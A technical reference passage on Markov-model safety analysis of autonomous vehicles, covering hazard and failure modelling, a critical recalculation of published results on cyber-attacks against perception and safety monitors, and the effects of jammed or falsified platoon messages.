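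When all the delays are exponential, the network is a Markov model. Möbius, the software in which the team built the network, can then solve it numerically. The solver tracks the probability of being in each state and calculates how it changes. For "detected late", with an average blindness of 0.8 seconds (a rate of 4,500 per hour), the equation is

dp_late/dt = 0.99 × 4500 × p_overlooked − 1000 × p_late

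The first term is the inflow from overlooked hazards, and the second is the outflow at a rate of 1,000 per hour, so the average stay in the state is 3.6 seconds. Each state has its own equation of this kind, and solving them together gives the probability of an accident by any chosen time.

The amount of computation the solver needs hardly depends on how rare accidents are. Simulation would run many random journeys and count the accidents. Estimating a probability of 0.001 with a relative standard error of 10% would take about 100,000 journeys of 9,100 hours each, of which about 100 would end in an accident. At 1.46 million hazards per journey, that means simulating nearly 150 billion hazards.

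### From a dynamic fault tree to a Markov model

An analyst can convert a dynamic fault tree, in which the order of events matters, into a Markov model. Suppose a vehicle has an accident if its monitor fails and then its driving policy fails. If the driving policy fails first, the working monitor stops the vehicle safely. A priority AND gate represents this order in the fault tree.

The conversion starts with both components working. For each state, the analyst asks which component could fail next and draws an arrow with that component's failure rate. States with the same failed components stay separate if the order affects the outcome. With illustrative rates of 0.001 per hour for the monitor and 0.002 for the driving policy, the arrows are:

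| From | Event | Rate per hour | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | Monitor fails | 0.001 | Only the monitor has failed |
| Both work | Driving policy fails | 0.002 | Vehicle stopped safely |
| Only the monitor has failed | Driving policy fails | 0.002 | Accident |

The last two destinations are absorbing. Over 100 hours, the probability of an accident is

(1/3) × (1 − exp(−0.3)) − exp(−0.2) × (1 − exp(−0.1)) = 0.0085

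The first term is the probability that the monitor fails within 100 hours and before the driving policy. The second subtracts the cases in which the driving policy is still working at the end. An ordinary AND gate would give 0.0173, about twice as much, because it also counts the safe order, in which the driving policy fails first. Repairing the monitor after an hour on average adds only one arrow to the model, back to "both work", and lowers the accident probability to about 0.0002. Storm, the solver in the drone toolchain described earlier, automates the conversion.

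### Why the number of states grows quickly

The number of states in a Markov model multiplies with each added component, because each of its conditions can combine with every condition of the others. In *Overall Markov diagram design and simulation example for scalable safety analysis*, a paper for the European reliability conference ESREL, Häring, Mopuru and colleagues (2023) model two cameras, two radars, two lidars and two satellite receivers. Each either works or has failed, which gives 2⁸ = 256 states. If the order of failures mattered throughout, there would be 109,601. The team's laptop could handle about 10,000 states in a one-hour calculation. A model of all 26 subsystems and functions in their vehicle design would need about 67 million states with two conditions each, and about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ with four.

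In the sensor model, the system fails permanently once both sensors of one type have failed, so some states, such as the one in which all eight sensors have failed, can't be reached. This leaves 189 reachable states out of 256, but the number still grows as sensors are added.

Each transition in the sensor model changes only one component, so the model leaves out common causes, such as an attack or a patch of fog that disables both cameras at once. It also omits road hazards, so it can estimate how long the sensors last but not how often the vehicle crashes.

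*Look both ways before crossing the street* (Rinaldo, 2024), a University of Bremen dissertation, converts a graph of component dependencies into a Markov model. Failures and attacks can both change a component's state, and one can make the other more likely. For example, if a cryptography module fails, the components that rely on it become easier to attack. Rinaldo considers exponential growth in the number of states the method's critical weakness, and keeps the model manageable by dividing the graph into modules and solving them partly by simulation.

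The hazard model is small because it treats the perception system as one component that either notices a hazard or does not. This suits a study of accidents better, but it does not show which sensor failed. A model like Häring's or Rinaldo's could supply the probability of a missed hazard if someone works out how often the remaining sensors miss one.

### Eight driving situations

The 2022 model covers only motorway driving at 100 to 130 km/h. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) extended it to roads with intersections. The extended model distinguishes eight situations, based on whether the vehicle is on a free road or in an intersection, fast or slow, and braking or not braking.

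"Fast" means above 15 m/s (54 km/h), the speed beyond which collisions between cars are likely to injure passengers severely. An accident therefore counts as serious in a fast situation and minor in a slow one. "Braking" means decelerating by at least 2 m/s² and represents a road hazard. Each of the four braking situations has its own "detected on time", "overlooked" and "detected late" states, and only braking situations can lead to an accident.

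Braking is easy to measure but is an imperfect sign of a hazard, because a routine stop at a red light may count as a hazard while an obstacle that the driver steers around does not. In the model, perception can also overlook a hazard each time the car enters a braking situation. A car that brakes from 60 to 40 km/h for a single obstacle crosses the 15 m/s threshold and enters a new braking situation, so it can "overlook" an obstacle it has already detected.

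#### Estimating the rates from human driving

The transition rates come from a private dataset of human driving on multi-lane roads with complex intersections, at speeds of up to 80 km/h. Of the 56 possible transitions between the eight situations, seven never occurred in the data and four occurred between one and four times each.

The published transition rates are inconsistent with the transition counts, and this affects the results. If several exponential delays compete to end a stay, each transition's rate should be the number of times it occurred divided by the total time spent in the starting situation. Of two transitions from the same situation, the more frequent one should therefore have the higher rate. But from fast driving in an intersection without braking, the transition to a free road occurred 2,599 times and has a rate of 948 per hour, while the transition to braking in the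 intersection occurred twice and has a rate of 1,800 per hour.

Each rate appears to be one divided by the average length of the stays that ended in that transition. For instance, a transition that occurred only once has a rate of 1,080 per hour, which would correspond to a single stay of 3.3 seconds. According to the paper's appendix, the model "initially" does not account for the large differences in counts.

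For fast driving on a free road without braking, the seven published rates add up to 1,832 per hour, so the modelled vehicle stays in this situation for an average of two seconds. Recalculating from the counts and rates gives about 18 seconds. The model therefore changes situation far too often and creates too many hazards, which inflates any result that depends on their number.

#### What the team could not measure

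Human driving data contain no information about a self-driving car's own failures. A manufacturer could measure how often and for how long its perception system overlooks hazards, but the study had to assume the frequency. Accident rates after timely or late detection are even harder to measure, and Popov and colleagues say it might be impossible to do so accurately. They therefore vary these rates, partly to find the highest value at which the vehicle would still be safe enough. They point out that a company with enough accidents to estimate these rates well could estimate the overall accident rate directly and more precisely. The model is therefore most useful early in design, for deciding how reliable each part has to be.

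### Results after 9,100 hours

The paper reports five studies, each with different failures switched on. The table gives the probability of an accident when failures can occur in all four braking situations.

| Study | Failures | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perception misses 0.001 of hazards | 0.001 | 0.0012 |
| 2 | Driving policy fails at 0.00001 per hour | 0.012 | just over 0.02 |
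| 3 | Driving policy fails at 0.00001 per hour; perception misses 0.0001 of hazards | 0.018 | 0.03 |
| 3 | Driving policy fails at 0.000001 per hour; perception misses 0.0001 of hazards | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| 4 | Perception misses 0.0001 of hazards; driving policy fails at 0.001 per hour, but only after late detection | about 0.0001 | about 0.0001 |

"Driving policy" here includes the safety monitor. In Studies 1 and 2, making the failures ten times rarer made accidents about ten times rarer. Study 5 combined various perception failures with the two driving-policy rates from Study 3, and its results fell into two groups, determined almost entirely by the driving-policy rate.

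The study also compared situations by letting perception fail in one at a time. Failures mattered most in fast driving on a free road, followed by fast driving in intersections, slow driving in intersections and slow driving on a free road. Popov and colleagues suggest that developers improve perception in that order. The order of the last two is doubtful. The data contain 586 transitions into slow braking in an intersection and at least 2,990 into slow braking on a free road, so a perception system with the same miss probability in both situations would overlook about five times as many hazards on the free road. The published order probably results from how the team estimated the rates.

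### Does the driving policy matter most?

Popov and colleagues conclude that the driving policy dominates the vehicle's safety. They describe the accident probabilities in Study 2 as two orders of magnitude above the highest in Study 1, although the published values for serious accidents, 0.012 and 0.001, differ by a factor of 12. They acknowledge that the two inputs are different kinds of quantity but still treat the comparison as indicative.

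The miss probability of 0.001 applies once per hazard, and a missed hazard is only the first step towards an accident. The driving-policy failure rate of 0.00001 per hour applies throughout braking situations in which the hazard has been detected, and each failure is an accident. Over 9,100 hours of continuous fast braking, this rate would give 0.091 accidents. The published figure of 0.012 is 13% of that, which implies that the modelled vehicle spends 13% of its time braking at high speed, compared with about 8% in the driving data. For a hazard lasting four seconds, the rate gives a failure probability of one in 90 million. Comparing the miss probability with the hourly rate therefore does not, by itself, show which component matters more.

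For a fair comparison, both have to be expressed as accidents per hour of braking. The driving policy contributes its failure rate. Perception contributes roughly the miss probability times the accident rate after late detection. Study 1 doesn't state that second rate, but Study 4 uses 0.001 per hour and gets about the same result for the same miss probability, so the value was probably similar. The contributions are then:

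- driving policy: 0.00001 per hour
- perception, missing 0.001 of hazards: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001 per hour
- perception, missing 0.01 of hazards: 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 per hour

Perception contributes as much to failure as the driving policy when it misses 1% of hazards, and five times as much at the 5% that Kosari and colleagues assume. The 2022 paper quotes 1% as an empirical estimate for a good detector, so that figure is not pessimistic. The two contributions are also equal at a miss probability of about 1% in the 2022 model, which avoids the problem of units by expressing both failures per hazard.

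The accident rate after late detection also looks low. For a hazard that lasts another 3.6 seconds, a rate of 0.001 per hour gives one accident per million late detections, whereas the 2022 model uses at least one in 10,000. With the 2022 value, perception would contribute ten times as much as the driving policy even if it missed only one in 1,000 hazards.

In Study 5, the miss probability never exceeds 0.0001 and the accident rate after late detection never exceeds 0.001 per hour. Perception therefore contributes at most 1% as much as the driving policy in every experiment, so the driving policy was bound to dominate. The result differs in Study 3, which allows accidents while a hazard is still overlooked. Making the driving policy ten times more reliable reduced the probability of a serious accident only from 0.018 to 0.006. If the driving policy's contribution fell tenfold and the rest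 stayed the same, the driving policy accounts for about 0.0013 of the 0.006 and overlooked hazards for 0.0047, or nearly four-fifths.

The study doesn't establish that improving the driving policy would prevent more accidents than improving perception, although a policy that has to handle almost every hazard must be extremely reliable. Which improvement would prevent more accidents depends on how often a particular vehicle misses hazards and how dangerous its late detections are, and nobody has measured the danger of late detections.

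### Testing the exponential and no-memory assumptions

Although the exponential distribution fitted the motorway data poorly, this may matter little for the final probability. Popov cites a 1975 result by Littlewood for models in which stays can have any distribution but the next state depends only on the present one. If accidents are rare compared with movements between the other states, the time to an accident is approximately exponential, with the rate

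λ = λ₁P₁ + λ₂P₂ + … + λₙPₙ

where λᵢ is the accident rate in state i and Pᵢ is the long-run share of time spent there. The shape of the individual stays drops out. In Study 2, for example, a rate of 0.00001 per hour and a share of 13% give 0.0000013 serious accidents per hour, or 0.012 over 9,100 hours. Popov (2024), in *AV IntersectionModels*, published two versions of the intersection model, one with accident states and one without. The second gives the long-run shares that the formula needs.

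Littlewood's result doesn't help if an analyst has the wrong accident rate for a state, and the distribution of time spent in the state can affect that rate. In the earlier example, a vehicle crashes if it overlooks a hazard for more than three seconds. This happens in 15% of cases if delays are exponentially distributed with an average of 1.6 seconds, but never if every delay lasts exactly 1.6 seconds. An analyst modeling such a vehicle therefore needs the measured distribution of delays, particularly the longest ones, and not just their average.

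A Markov model also assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state, not on how the system reached it. After an overlooked hazard, the next one is no more likely to be overlooked, although fog might hide both. Suppose, for illustration, that fog is present 5% of the time. In fog, perception misses 1% of hazards, and 0.1% of late detections end in an accident. In clear weather, both probabilities are 0.01%. Multiplying the time-averaged probabilities gives 8.6 accidents per 100 million hazards, but calculating fog and clear weather separately gives 51, about six times as many. The analyst can correct this by adding the weather to the states, which doubles their number and requires separate estimates for fog.

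## Accident probability when perception or the monitor is compromised

Kosari and colleagues combined the motorway hazard model with a model of cyber-attacks to estimate how much each of the five vulnerability modes raises the probability of an accident. They report that weakening the safety monitor is far more dangerous than any other single change, and that all the changes together make an accident almost certain within 100 hours of driving. Recalculation confirms the result for the combined changes, but the published figures appear to understate the danger of attacks on perception.

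### The attack model

The attack model has two states, "OK" and "compromised". Attacks arrive at 0.1 per hour and each succeeds with probability 0.5, so successful attacks occur at 0.05 per hour, or one every 20 hours on average. The recovery rate is 0.0001 per hour, so a compromised vehicle takes an average of 10,000 hours (more than a year of non-stop driving) to return to normal. Further attacks on a compromised vehicle have no effect.

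With these rates, attackers compromise 99.3% of vehicles within the first 100 hours, and in the long run a vehicle spends 99.8% of its time compromised. The experiments therefore model a vehicle that is compromised early and rarely repaired.

The hazard model and the attack model share the state "compromised". While a vehicle is in that state, the hazard model multiplies one or more of its failure rates or probabilities. This approach comes from Popov's earlier studies of software under attack.

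The vehicle differs slightly from the one in the 2022 motorway study. Hazards still begin at 197.4 per hour of hazard-free driving, but perception now misses 5% of them. Kosari and colleagues justify a high value by citing reported failure rates above 2%. The accident rate is 0.001 per hour during a hazard detected on time and 0.01 per hour after a delayed detection. Hazards detected on time last 4.2 seconds on average, so the first rate amounts to about 1.2 accidents per million such hazards.

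Kosari and colleagues write that the vehicle's parameters come from public datasets. The frequency and duration of hazards do, but the accident rates cannot, because their source, Popov and colleagues, had no data on those rates.

### The seven experiments

The first experiment is a baseline with attacks "disabled". Five more apply one multiplier each, and a final experiment applies all five. Each multiplier is ten, except the one for the duration of blindness, which is a thousand.

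| Experiment | Change while the vehicle is compromised | Published accident probability at 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (baseline) | 0.4165% |
| 2 | Monitor fails 10 times as often on hazards detected on time | 14% |
| 3 | Perception stays blind to a missed hazard 1,000 times as long | 0.4189% |
| 4 | Perception misses 10 times as many hazards | 0.4165% |
| 5 | Monitor fails 10 times as often on hazards detected late | 0.4165% |
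| 6 | Monitor fails 10 times as often on overlooked hazards | 0.4165% |
| 7 | All of the above | over 90% |

Kosari and colleagues attribute the large effect of weakening the monitor to the lack of any further barrier. For the 95% of hazards that perception detects on time, the chance of an accident depends only on the monitor's failure rate. Making the monitor worse at handling missed hazards has little effect while perception misses only 5% of hazards. Raising the missed share to 50% also has little effect while the accident rate per missed hazard stays low.

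When all the modes occur together, they remove all these barriers. The vehicle misses half of all hazards and goes much longer without detecting them, and each hazard is more likely to lead to an accident. Kosari and colleagues call the combined effect "quite surprising" and warn that safety analysts, who often consider one failure at a time, can badly misjudge an attack that causes several.

They also acknowledge that the attack rate and the success probability have no empirical basis and probably vary widely between settings. They suggest looking for data or testing a range of values in future work. The multipliers are assumptions too, chosen to make the affected rate or probability at least ten times worse.

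### Why the baseline looks too low

The published baseline accident probability of 0.4165% at 100 hours conflicts with the other results. Raising one failure rate tenfold can raise the overall accident rate at most tenfold, which would bring the probability to 4.1%, but the published figure for the weakened monitor is 14%.

The baseline accident probability also rises too slowly. A vehicle with a constant accident rate and a 0.4165% chance of an accident in 100 hours would have a 32% chance in 9,100 hours, but the published figure is 0.79%. These figures imply that more than half of the accidents happen in the first 100 hours and that the accident rate is about a hundred times lower afterwards. Nothing in the hazard model could make driving so much safer after a few days, because hazards come and go within seconds. The only slow process is in the attack model, which should not affect a baseline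 without attacks.

The earlier study by Popov and colleagues provides a third check. In their model, a monitor that fails on one in a million hazards detected on time gives an accident probability above 80% after 9,100 hours. Kosari and colleagues use the same hazard frequency and a slightly worse monitor, so their baseline accident probability should be at least as high, but it is about a hundred times lower.

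### Reconstructing the baseline

A reconstruction made for this reference suggests that the cause is the value given to inactive multipliers. Kosari and colleagues write that they started with all the multipliers "set to 0" and activated them one at a time. But a multiplier has to be 1 to leave a failure rate unchanged, and setting it to 0 eliminates the failure. If the inactive multipliers were 0, the vehicle in the baseline could not have an accident after a successful attack.

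In that case, accidents can happen only before the first successful attack and in the rare periods after a recovery. The first step is to work out how long these periods last. Let a be the rate of successful attacks (0.05 per hour) and r the recovery rate (0.0001 per hour). A vehicle that starts uncompromised is still or again uncompromised at time s with probability

r/(a + r) + a/(a + r) × exp(−(a + r)s)

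Adding this up from 0 to t gives the expected number of uncompromised hours:

U(t) = rt/(a + r) + a(1 − exp(−(a + r)t))/(a + r)²

The second term is close to 20 hours, the average wait for the first successful attack. The first term adds about two hours for every further thousand. An accident rate of about 0.000209 per hour matches the first published value. Applying this rate to the uncompromised hours, and assuming no accidents at any other time, reproduces the rest of the column.

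| Time | Uncompromised hours | Reconstructed baseline | Published baseline | Same accident rate with no attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 h | 20.0 | 0.42% | 0.42% | 2.1% |
| 1,100 h | 22.1 | 0.46% | 0.46% | 21% |
| 5,100 h | 30.1 | 0.63% | 0.63% | 66% |
| 9,100 h | 38.1 | 0.79% | 0.79% | 85% |

The last column shows the expected baseline without attacks. Its value at 9,100 hours agrees with the earlier study's result of above 80%.

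Zero multipliers would also explain the other small results. In the experiment with tenfold misses, a compromised vehicle overlooks half of all hazards, but its accident rates would be zero, so the misses would cause no accidents. In the two experiments where the monitor fails more often on overlooked or late hazards, the probability of missing a hazard would be zero, so no such hazards would occur. The published columns are consistent with this explanation, since they match the baseline almost to the last printed digit at all ten time points. The numerical solver was accurate to one part in a billion, so the columns would differ more if the extra failures had caused even a few accidents.

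The reconstruction does not explain why the column for longer blindness is about 0.6% higher than the baseline throughout (0.4189% against 0.4165% at 100 hours). With zero multipliers, the two should be almost identical. The model files would show how the multipliers enter the model, which could prove the reconstruction wrong. The published numbers do rule out the possibility that the model adds each multiplier instead of multiplying by it, so that 0 means "unchanged". In that case the baseline would have a constant accident rate, and it does not.

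Later work provides no correction. Kosari's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Cyber-Resilience of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs)*, continues the project with Möbius models of a vehicle under attack and with various defences. Its abstract gives no accident probabilities and does not mention revising the 2022 results. In the 2026 talk, Popov again says that the unreliability of monitors affects safety most. That ranking comes from the models without attacks, so an error in the 2022 baseline would not affect it.

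### The ranking with multipliers of 1

With the inactive multipliers set to 1, a simple illustrative chain is enough to recalculate the ranking. Its four states are hazard-free driving, hazards detected on time, missed hazards and accidents. The missed-hazard state covers both overlooked and late-detected hazards and has an accident rate of 0.01 per hour. Kosari and colleagues do not list the normal duration of blindness, so the chain uses 0.8 seconds (a rate of 4,500 per hour) from the motorway study. Popov and colleagues use the same value for fast driving on a free road in their intersection model.

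The accident rate without an attack follows in three steps:

1. The average time from the start of one hazard to the start of the next is 1/197.4 + 0.95/856.3 + 0.05/4500 = 0.00619 hours, which makes 162 hazards per hour.
2. The average number of accidents per hazard is 0.95 × 0.001/856.3 + 0.05 × 0.01/4500 = 0.00000122. Missed hazards account for 9% of this.
3. Multiplying the two gives 0.000197 accidents per hour, or a 2.0% probability over 100 hours.

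This is 6% below the 0.000209 from the reconstruction, a close match for a chain with so few states. It is also about 20 times the human benchmark, so the vehicle in these experiments would be unacceptable even without an attack.

For an attacked vehicle, let h₀ be the accident rate before the attack succeeds and h₁ the rate afterwards. Recovery is so slow that it makes no visible difference over 100 hours. Without it, the accident probability is

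P = 1 − exp(−(a + h₀)t) − a × (exp(−h₁t) − exp(−(a + h₀)t)) / (a + h₀ − h₁)

The first subtracted term is the probability that the vehicle has had neither a successful attack nor an accident. The second is the probability that an attack has succeeded but no accident has followed yet.

| Change while compromised | Accidents per hour while compromised | Reworked probability at 100 hours | Published probability at 100 hours |
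|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000197 | 2.0% | 0.42% |
| Monitor 10 times worse on hazards detected on time | 0.00181 | 13.8% | 14% |
| 10 times as many missed hazards | 0.000294 | 2.7% | 0.42% |
| Blindness 1,000 times as long | 0.00649 | 40% | 0.42% |
| Monitor 10 times worse on missed hazards | 0.000359 | 3.2% | 0.42% (overlooked and late hazards separately) |
| All combined | 0.0951 | 98.6% | over 90% |

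The two large published results hardly change. When all the multipliers are active, none is zero. When the monitor is weakened, nearly all accidents come from the failure rate that the experiment multiplies, so setting the other multipliers to 0 or 1 makes little difference.

The claim that attacks on perception have a negligible effect does not hold. Longer periods of blindness now lead to more accidents than the weakened monitor does, and a tenfold increase in misses raises the accident rate of a compromised vehicle by about half. The values depend on the Markov chain. For example, if a missed hazard normally lasted 3.6 seconds, the result for a tenfold increase in misses would be 7.5% instead of 2.7%, and the baseline would be 2.6%.

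The conclusion about combined attacks still holds. Made separately, the four changes add 0.0016, 0.0001, 0.0063 and 0.0002 accidents per hour, or about 0.008 in total. Made together, they add 0.095, nearly twelve times as much. This is because accidents from missed hazards depend on the product of three quantities: how often perception misses a hazard, how long the vehicle stays blind to it, and how dangerous each hour of blindness is. An attack that changes all three therefore multiplies their effects.

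The increase in the Markov chain is smaller than the product of the individual factors, 10 × 1,000 × 10 = 100,000, because a vehicle that is still blind to one hazard does not encounter another. The vehicle spends 95% of its time blind, and its overall accident rate cannot exceed the rate in that state, 0.1 per hour.

### A thousandfold change is not comparable with a tenfold one

Longer blindness ranks first in the reworked table largely because its multiplier is a hundred times larger than the others. With a multiplier of ten, it gives an accident probability of 3.2%, compared with 13.8% for the weakened monitor. With a multiplier of a thousand for both, the probabilities are 40% and 99%.

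A thousandfold increase is also hard to reconcile with the definition of a road hazard. It extends the average blindness from 0.8 seconds to more than 13 minutes, and in the chain the hazard lasts just as long. Real hazards on the motorway lasted about four seconds, whether or not anyone noticed them. A jammed sensor might stay blind for 13 minutes, but the vehicle would then miss a long series of short hazards. An analyst should model such an attack as a higher probability of missing each hazard, with blindness that lasts until the hazard ends.

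The choice of multiplier also affects the comparison between whole components. An attacker who controls the perception system can presumably make it miss more hazards and stay blind to them for longer, and one who controls the monitor can make it fail in all three situations. The table below groups the modes by component. All multipliers are ten except the one for blindness, which varies by column.

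| Compromised component | Blind for 4.2 s, as long as a typical hazard | Blind for 8 s (tenfold) | Blind for 13 min (thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception only | 8% | 13% | 53% |
| Monitor only | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Both | 55% | 73% | 99% |

These are accident probabilities at 100 hours, compared with 2.0% without an attack. Depending on the column, attacking perception is about half as harmful as attacking the monitor, about equally harmful, or several times more harmful. In every column, attacking both is much worse than attacking either alone, so this finding does not depend on the thousandfold multiplier.

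The likelihood that an attacker reaches both perception and the monitor depends on the vehicle's design. Kosari and colleagues describe several weaknesses of the controller area network (CAN), over which a car's electronic units exchange messages. Every unit on the network receives each message, and nothing in the message proves who sent it. An attacker who takes over one unit could therefore send false data to others. If perception and the monitor both rely on this network, a single intrusion may affect both, and the bottom row of the table is relevant.

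### How dangerous is a missed hazard?

The ranking depends even more on the accident rate after a missed hazard, which nobody has measured. At 0.01 accidents per hour, a vehicle would drive for an average of 100 hours without detecting a hazard directly ahead before it crashed. In the Markov chain, about two in a million missed hazards end in an accident, compared with 1.2 in a million hazards detected on time. The chain therefore treats missing a hazard as only about twice as dangerous as detecting it on time, which is hard to believe.

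The motorway study by Popov and colleagues assumes a much greater danger. With its lower values, a missed hazard leads to an accident in about 109 of a million cases. Putting this figure into the chain and keeping everything else the same changes the order of the two tenfold attacks:

| Change while compromised | 2 accidents per million missed hazards | 109 accidents per million missed hazards |
|---|---|---|
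| None | 2.0% | 10% |
| Monitor 10 times worse on hazards detected on time | 13.8% | 21% |
| 10 times as many missed hazards | 2.7% | 54% |

The two attacks are equally harmful at about 21.5 accidents per million missed hazards. Above that rate, hiding hazards from perception does more harm than weakening the monitor. The figure of 109 is also an assumption, so the table cannot show which attack is worse for a real vehicle. But it does show that the monitor ranks first in the published ranking because of a low estimate of the danger of missed hazards and the probable error in the multipliers.

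A manufacturer could improve this estimate by replaying recorded hazards in a simulator, hiding the other car from the perception system for a set time, and counting the collisions. The spoofing experiments described earlier suggest that the number of collisions would depend strongly on how far away the other car is when it reappears.

### How much depends on the attack rate

A rate of 0.1 attacks per hour means one attack on each vehicle every ten hours of driving, which is probably far too high for most private cars. The next table keeps the reworked chain and the published multipliers but lowers the rate of successful attacks by factors of ten and a hundred.

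| Successful attacks per hour | Weakened monitor (hazards detected on time) | Blindness 1,000 times as long | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13.8% | 40% | 98.6% |
| 0.005 | 5.1% | 13% | 37% |
| 0.0005 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 6.2% |

The order of the three attacks stays the same, but the differences shrink. At the lowest rate, attacks succeed against only about 5% of vehicles within 100 hours, and the 2.0% risk without attacks makes up most of the total risk for the weakened monitor. The published 14% and 90% are therefore best read as the risk to a vehicle that an attacker has almost certainly compromised within the first few days.

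For a fleet, it is more useful to keep the accident rate of a compromised vehicle separate from the share of vehicles that are compromised. The accident rate depends on the vehicle's design and the type of attack, and engineers can study it in simulations and on test tracks. The share depends on attackers and on how quickly the operator repairs the damage. With the combined attack, a compromised vehicle has 0.095 accidents per hour, about 480 times the rate of an uncompromised one. If one vehicle in 480 were compromised this way at any given time, the fleet would have about twice as many accidents as without attacks.

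## Jammed and falsified messages between vehicles

The experiments by Kosari and colleagues concern one vehicle with its own perception system and monitor. An attacker can also affect a connected vehicle through the radio messages it receives, without tampering with its sensors or software.

Jammed and falsified messages matter most in a platoon, a line of vehicles that drive close together and coordinate their speeds by radio. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) lets each vehicle start braking as soon as it receives a message that the one ahead is braking, before the gap has noticeably shrunk. *On the evaluation of the impact of jamming attacks* (Malik, 2026) explains that controllers that keep a fixed distance rely almost entirely on timely messages, while those that keep a fixed time gap can use the vehicle's own radar or lidar.

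A single false message from roadside equipment can reach many cars. For example, if 1,200 connected vehicles pass a transmitter each hour, a false warning broadcast for ten minutes reaches 200 of them. The message is a common cause of failure, like the attack that hides an object from two sensors, but the failures occur in different vehicles.

### Lost, late and false messages

A lost message leaves the receiver with old information. In the platoon model of Chen and Cetinkaya (2025), in *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis*, the following vehicle simply keeps the last value it received. If that value was "no braking", the vehicle goes on as if nobody had braked. A late message is correct but describes the past, and a false one gives wrong information over a working link. In the Markov model of road hazards, they change different quantities:

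| Message | Effect on the receiving vehicle | Quantity changed |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | Misses the hazard until another message or its own sensors reveal it | Probability of overlooking a hazard |
| Late | Detects the hazard after a delay | Duration of blindness, and so the rate of moving from "overlooked" to "detected late" |
| False | Brakes for nothing, ignores a real hazard, or speeds up towards the car ahead | Rate of false hazards; probability of overlooking a hazard; rate of accidents that begin without a road hazard |

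Different attacks can have the same effect on messages. Malik simulates a delay attack by raising the radio signal's travel time, normally about a microsecond over 300 metres, to at least one second. Extending the delay to the end of the simulation turns it into a denial-of-service attack, in which no message arrives. Malik also simulates jamming with broadband noise and "deceptive" jamming with imitation signals. In the simulator, both make genuine signals harder to receive, so messages are lost. In reality, a receiver might accept an imitation signal as genuine, resulting in a false message. Malik warns that such simulations show the kind of effect an attack has, but not the precise thresholds at which it becomes dangerous on a real road.

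### Five lost messages in a row

Two cars travelling 11 metres apart at 25 m/s (90 km/h) illustrate how many lost messages a platoon can tolerate. The front car, which sends ten messages per second, brakes at 6 m/s². The rear car has no radar, so it brakes equally hard only once a message about the braking gets through.

Since both cars brake equally from the same speed, each second of delay makes the rear car stop 25 metres further along the road. Four lost messages delay its braking by 0.4 seconds, which adds 10 metres, and it stops one metre behind the front car. Five add 12.5 metres, and the rear car hits the front car at a relative speed of 3 m/s (11 km/h). If no message gets through, the cars collide after 1.9 seconds at a relative speed of 41 km/h.

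If the channel loses each message independently with a probability of 0.1, the probability of losing five in a row is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. If jamming raises the loss probability to 0.9, it is 0.9⁵ = 0.59. Single losses are nine times as common as before, but the dangerous run of five is 59,000 times as likely. (Even on the clear channel, a run of five occurs about once every three hours, but it does harm only if the front car starts braking just then.)

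Most vehicles would do better than the rear car in this example. In Chen and Cetinkaya's model, only the desired acceleration of the car ahead travels by radio. The controller also responds to the gap and to how fast it is changing, so a vehicle that loses messages still brakes, but later. They still warn that sudden braking during message loss can cause a collision, even in a "string-stable" platoon, where disturbances do not grow as they pass from car to car. They also track the smallest gap throughout the manoeuvre, because two cars can collide before reaching stopping positions that are safely apart.

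### A channel that is clear or jammed

Chen and Cetinkaya simulate message losses either as independent events with a fixed probability or as a regular pattern, with a set number of losses between successful messages. Neither method represents a channel that is good most of the time but very bad for a minute.

Suppose the channel in the two-car example is jammed 1% of the time. The average loss probability is then 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108. An analyst who used this average would calculate the probability of five losses in a row as 0.108⁵ = 0.000015. Calculating the jammed and unjammed cases separately gives 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.59 = 0.0059, which is about 400 times higher.

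A Markov model with two states, "clear" and "jammed", avoids this error. If clear periods last 99 minutes on average and jammed periods last one minute, the transition rates are 0.606 per hour from clear to jammed and 60 per hour back, so the channel is jammed 0.606/(0.606 + 60) = 1% of the time. If the front car brakes hard once every ten hours, the collision rate is 0.1 × 0.00001 = 0.000001 per hour in the clear state and 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.059 per hour in the jammed state. Weighting each rate by the share of time in its state gives 0.00059 collisions per hour, nearly all of them during jamming. An attacker who jams only when the front car brakes could bring the rate close to 0.059 per hour.

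If the same 1% of jamming came in random bursts so short that each affected only one message, losses would again be independent and the probability of losing five in a row would fall back to 0.000015. An analyst therefore needs to know how long the jammed periods last as well as the average loss on a road.

### The University of Pisa study

Falsified messages are harder to represent with a few states because their effect depends on how the controller responds. Bernardeschi, Fagiolini and colleagues at the University of Pisa therefore simulated the controller itself in *Statistical Model Checking for the Analysis of Attacks in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

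Their platoon has a leader, car 0, and three followers. Each car sends its position, speed and acceleration over the mobile network to a server at the edge of the network. Every 10 milliseconds, the server calculates a desired acceleration for each follower and sends it back. Messages take 33 milliseconds on average in each direction, with exponentially distributed delays. For car i, the desired acceleration is

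uᵢ = 0.5aᵢ₋₁ + 0.5a₀ − 0.3(vᵢ − vᵢ₋₁) − 0.1(vᵢ − v₀) − 0.04(D − dᵢ)

where a is acceleration, v is speed, dᵢ is the gap to the car ahead and D is the desired gap of 11 metres. The first two terms copy the acceleration of the car ahead and of the leader. The next two reduce differences in speed, and the last one slows the car if it is too close.

#### Injecting the attack

The team modeled the platoon in UPPAAL as timed automata, whose clocks determine when the system may or must move to another state. UPPAAL also lets a clock run at a variable rate. A clock that advances at a rate equal to a car's speed records the car's position, so the same model can contain physics, network delays and a driver. The leader's driver picks one of three styles at random: constant acceleration, steadily changing acceleration, or alternating between speeding up, cruising and slowing down.

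Each car has a true position, speed and acceleration, and reports a value for each. The true and reported values agree until 30 seconds into the simulation, when Car 1 enters an "attack" state and a wave of amplitude A distorts its reported acceleration. Its reported speed and position change to match the false acceleration, which makes the falsification harder to notice.

With A = −0.08, car 1 gradually closed in on the leader and hit it, and the cars behind ran into the wreck. The pile-up partly reflects the assumption that crashed cars stop instantly. With A = +0.08, car 1 fell back and no cars crashed.

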